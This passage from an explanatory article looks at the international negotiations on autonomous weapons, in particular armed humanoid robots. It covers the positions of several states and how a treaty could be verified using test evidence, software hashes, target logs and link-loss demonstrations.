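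The American directive makes a similar distinction between people and equipment, but uses it to decide which supervised defensive weapons can skip senior review. The ICRC would prohibit using autonomous weapons against people. The main reason to treat people differently is that anyone, including a tank's crew, may surrender or be too badly wounded to fight, which changes their legal status.

The hardest cases involve people and equipment together. A humanoid that fired at a machine gun in a window would very probably kill the gunner, and its army might say that the robot had targeted only the gun. The word "directly" makes that defence possible. A treaty would need to specify how its rules apply when a robot's software recognises a weapon by the person holding it.

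The ban also has a military drawback. If the link fails inside the flats, the robot can't fire at an enemy soldier it has just found, even if he is about to shoot the squad behind it. Supporters of the ban have to accept this, but they can reply that the squad could wait for a wired link or keep its own soldiers ready to fire, while a resident who looks like a gunman can't take similar precautions.

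### What the governments want

At the September preparatory meeting, Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It described human control as important but wanted each state to choose the "specific forms and methods" of control. That would let an army count the decision to send a humanoid into a building as human control, even if nobody supervised the robot afterwards. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. A robot could in theory hold its fire where a frightened soldier would shoot, but Russia offered no test results showing that any robot does this.

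The United States asked for a multi-year mandate, more meeting time, and subgroups on legal and technical issues. It proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to autonomous weapons. In November, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which cites Reuters.

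China's statement was much shorter. It welcomed the report, supported developing rules within the convention and called for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In 2021, Human Rights Watch listed China among the countries that wanted new international law, but "on use only". A treaty limited to use would let the PLA build and store armed humanoids that it had promised not to use. China's September statement gave little indication of whether this was still its position.

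The evidence on Ukraine's position is secondhand. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, lists Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or could accept one. Binding rules might hurt Ukraine more than they would most supporters, because its drone makers want more autonomy to counter jamming and Russia could refuse to join.

The states that want a treaty disagree about how to get one. Austria warned that another mandate for discussion would settle nothing. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. Panama suggested that the group meet for no more than five days a year if it was only going to repeat the last ten years' discussions.

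A separate treaty would avoid the veto, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. But South Africa, which also wants negotiations, cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, because the convention brings together states with different security interests and technical abilities. This objection is strong for humanoids because the United States and China are two of the main countries developing them for military use, and a treaty without either would leave out much of that work.

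### What an inspector could check

Any treaty would also have to deal with cheating. Inspectors can count missile silos because a silo is large, stays in place and has one obvious use. An armed humanoid may be the same machine as an unarmed one, with different software and a rifle in its hands. If inspectors found 500 humanoids stored next to 500 rifles, they would learn almost nothing about whether the robots could choose human targets. An army could also install the targeting software after the inspectors left.

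The chair's definition makes this harder because it depends on what the robot can do. The December draft has no inspection system. It encourages states to exchange practices on legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and relies on each state to investigate its own incidents.

Inspectors could learn more from test evidence than from a count of robots. They would need much the same information as the lawyers who review a new weapon, including the software version and how the army tested it. During the September talks, a delegate asked the group to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations", according to a United Nations transcript. Inspectors could use that wording to distinguish a test in a furnished, smoke-filled flat from one in a bright, empty room.

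The inspectors would then need to know whether robots in the field ran the tested version. A cryptographic hash, which isn't in the December draft, could help them check. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one instruction almost certainly gives a different one. A state could deposit the string for its tested software with an international body without revealing the code. If a humanoid later killed a family, investigators could calculate the string for the software in the robot's memory and compare it with the deposited one.

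A match would show that the robot was running the declared software, but not that the software was safe. The state would also have to hand over the robot or let outsiders read its memory, and they would have to trust the equipment that read it. A record of target selections, operator approvals and lost communication links would be at least as important, because even the tested software might have followed an unlawful instruction.

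States could also declare their procedures and demonstrate them. At an exercise, observers could cut the radio link after an operator selects a target and check whether the robot's rifle locks. An army might prepare one robot specially for the occasion, so the observers should choose the robot themselves and record its software hash.

Governments have serious reasons to resist sharing source code, training data and target records. An enemy could use the code and data to learn which disguises fool the robot, and companies don't want competitors to see either. Target records might become evidence against a state's own officers. In September, Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets".

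The American proposal for voluntary exchanges is a modest alternative, but it depends on what states choose to share. The Pentagon removed its testing reports from public view in August, which suggests that the United States might not share much about failures.

States could begin by sharing results that reveal little about how the software works. For example, an army could declare that its humanoids lock their rifles within a quarter of a second of losing the operator's signal. It could then let observers measure the delay without telling them which signal the robot monitors.
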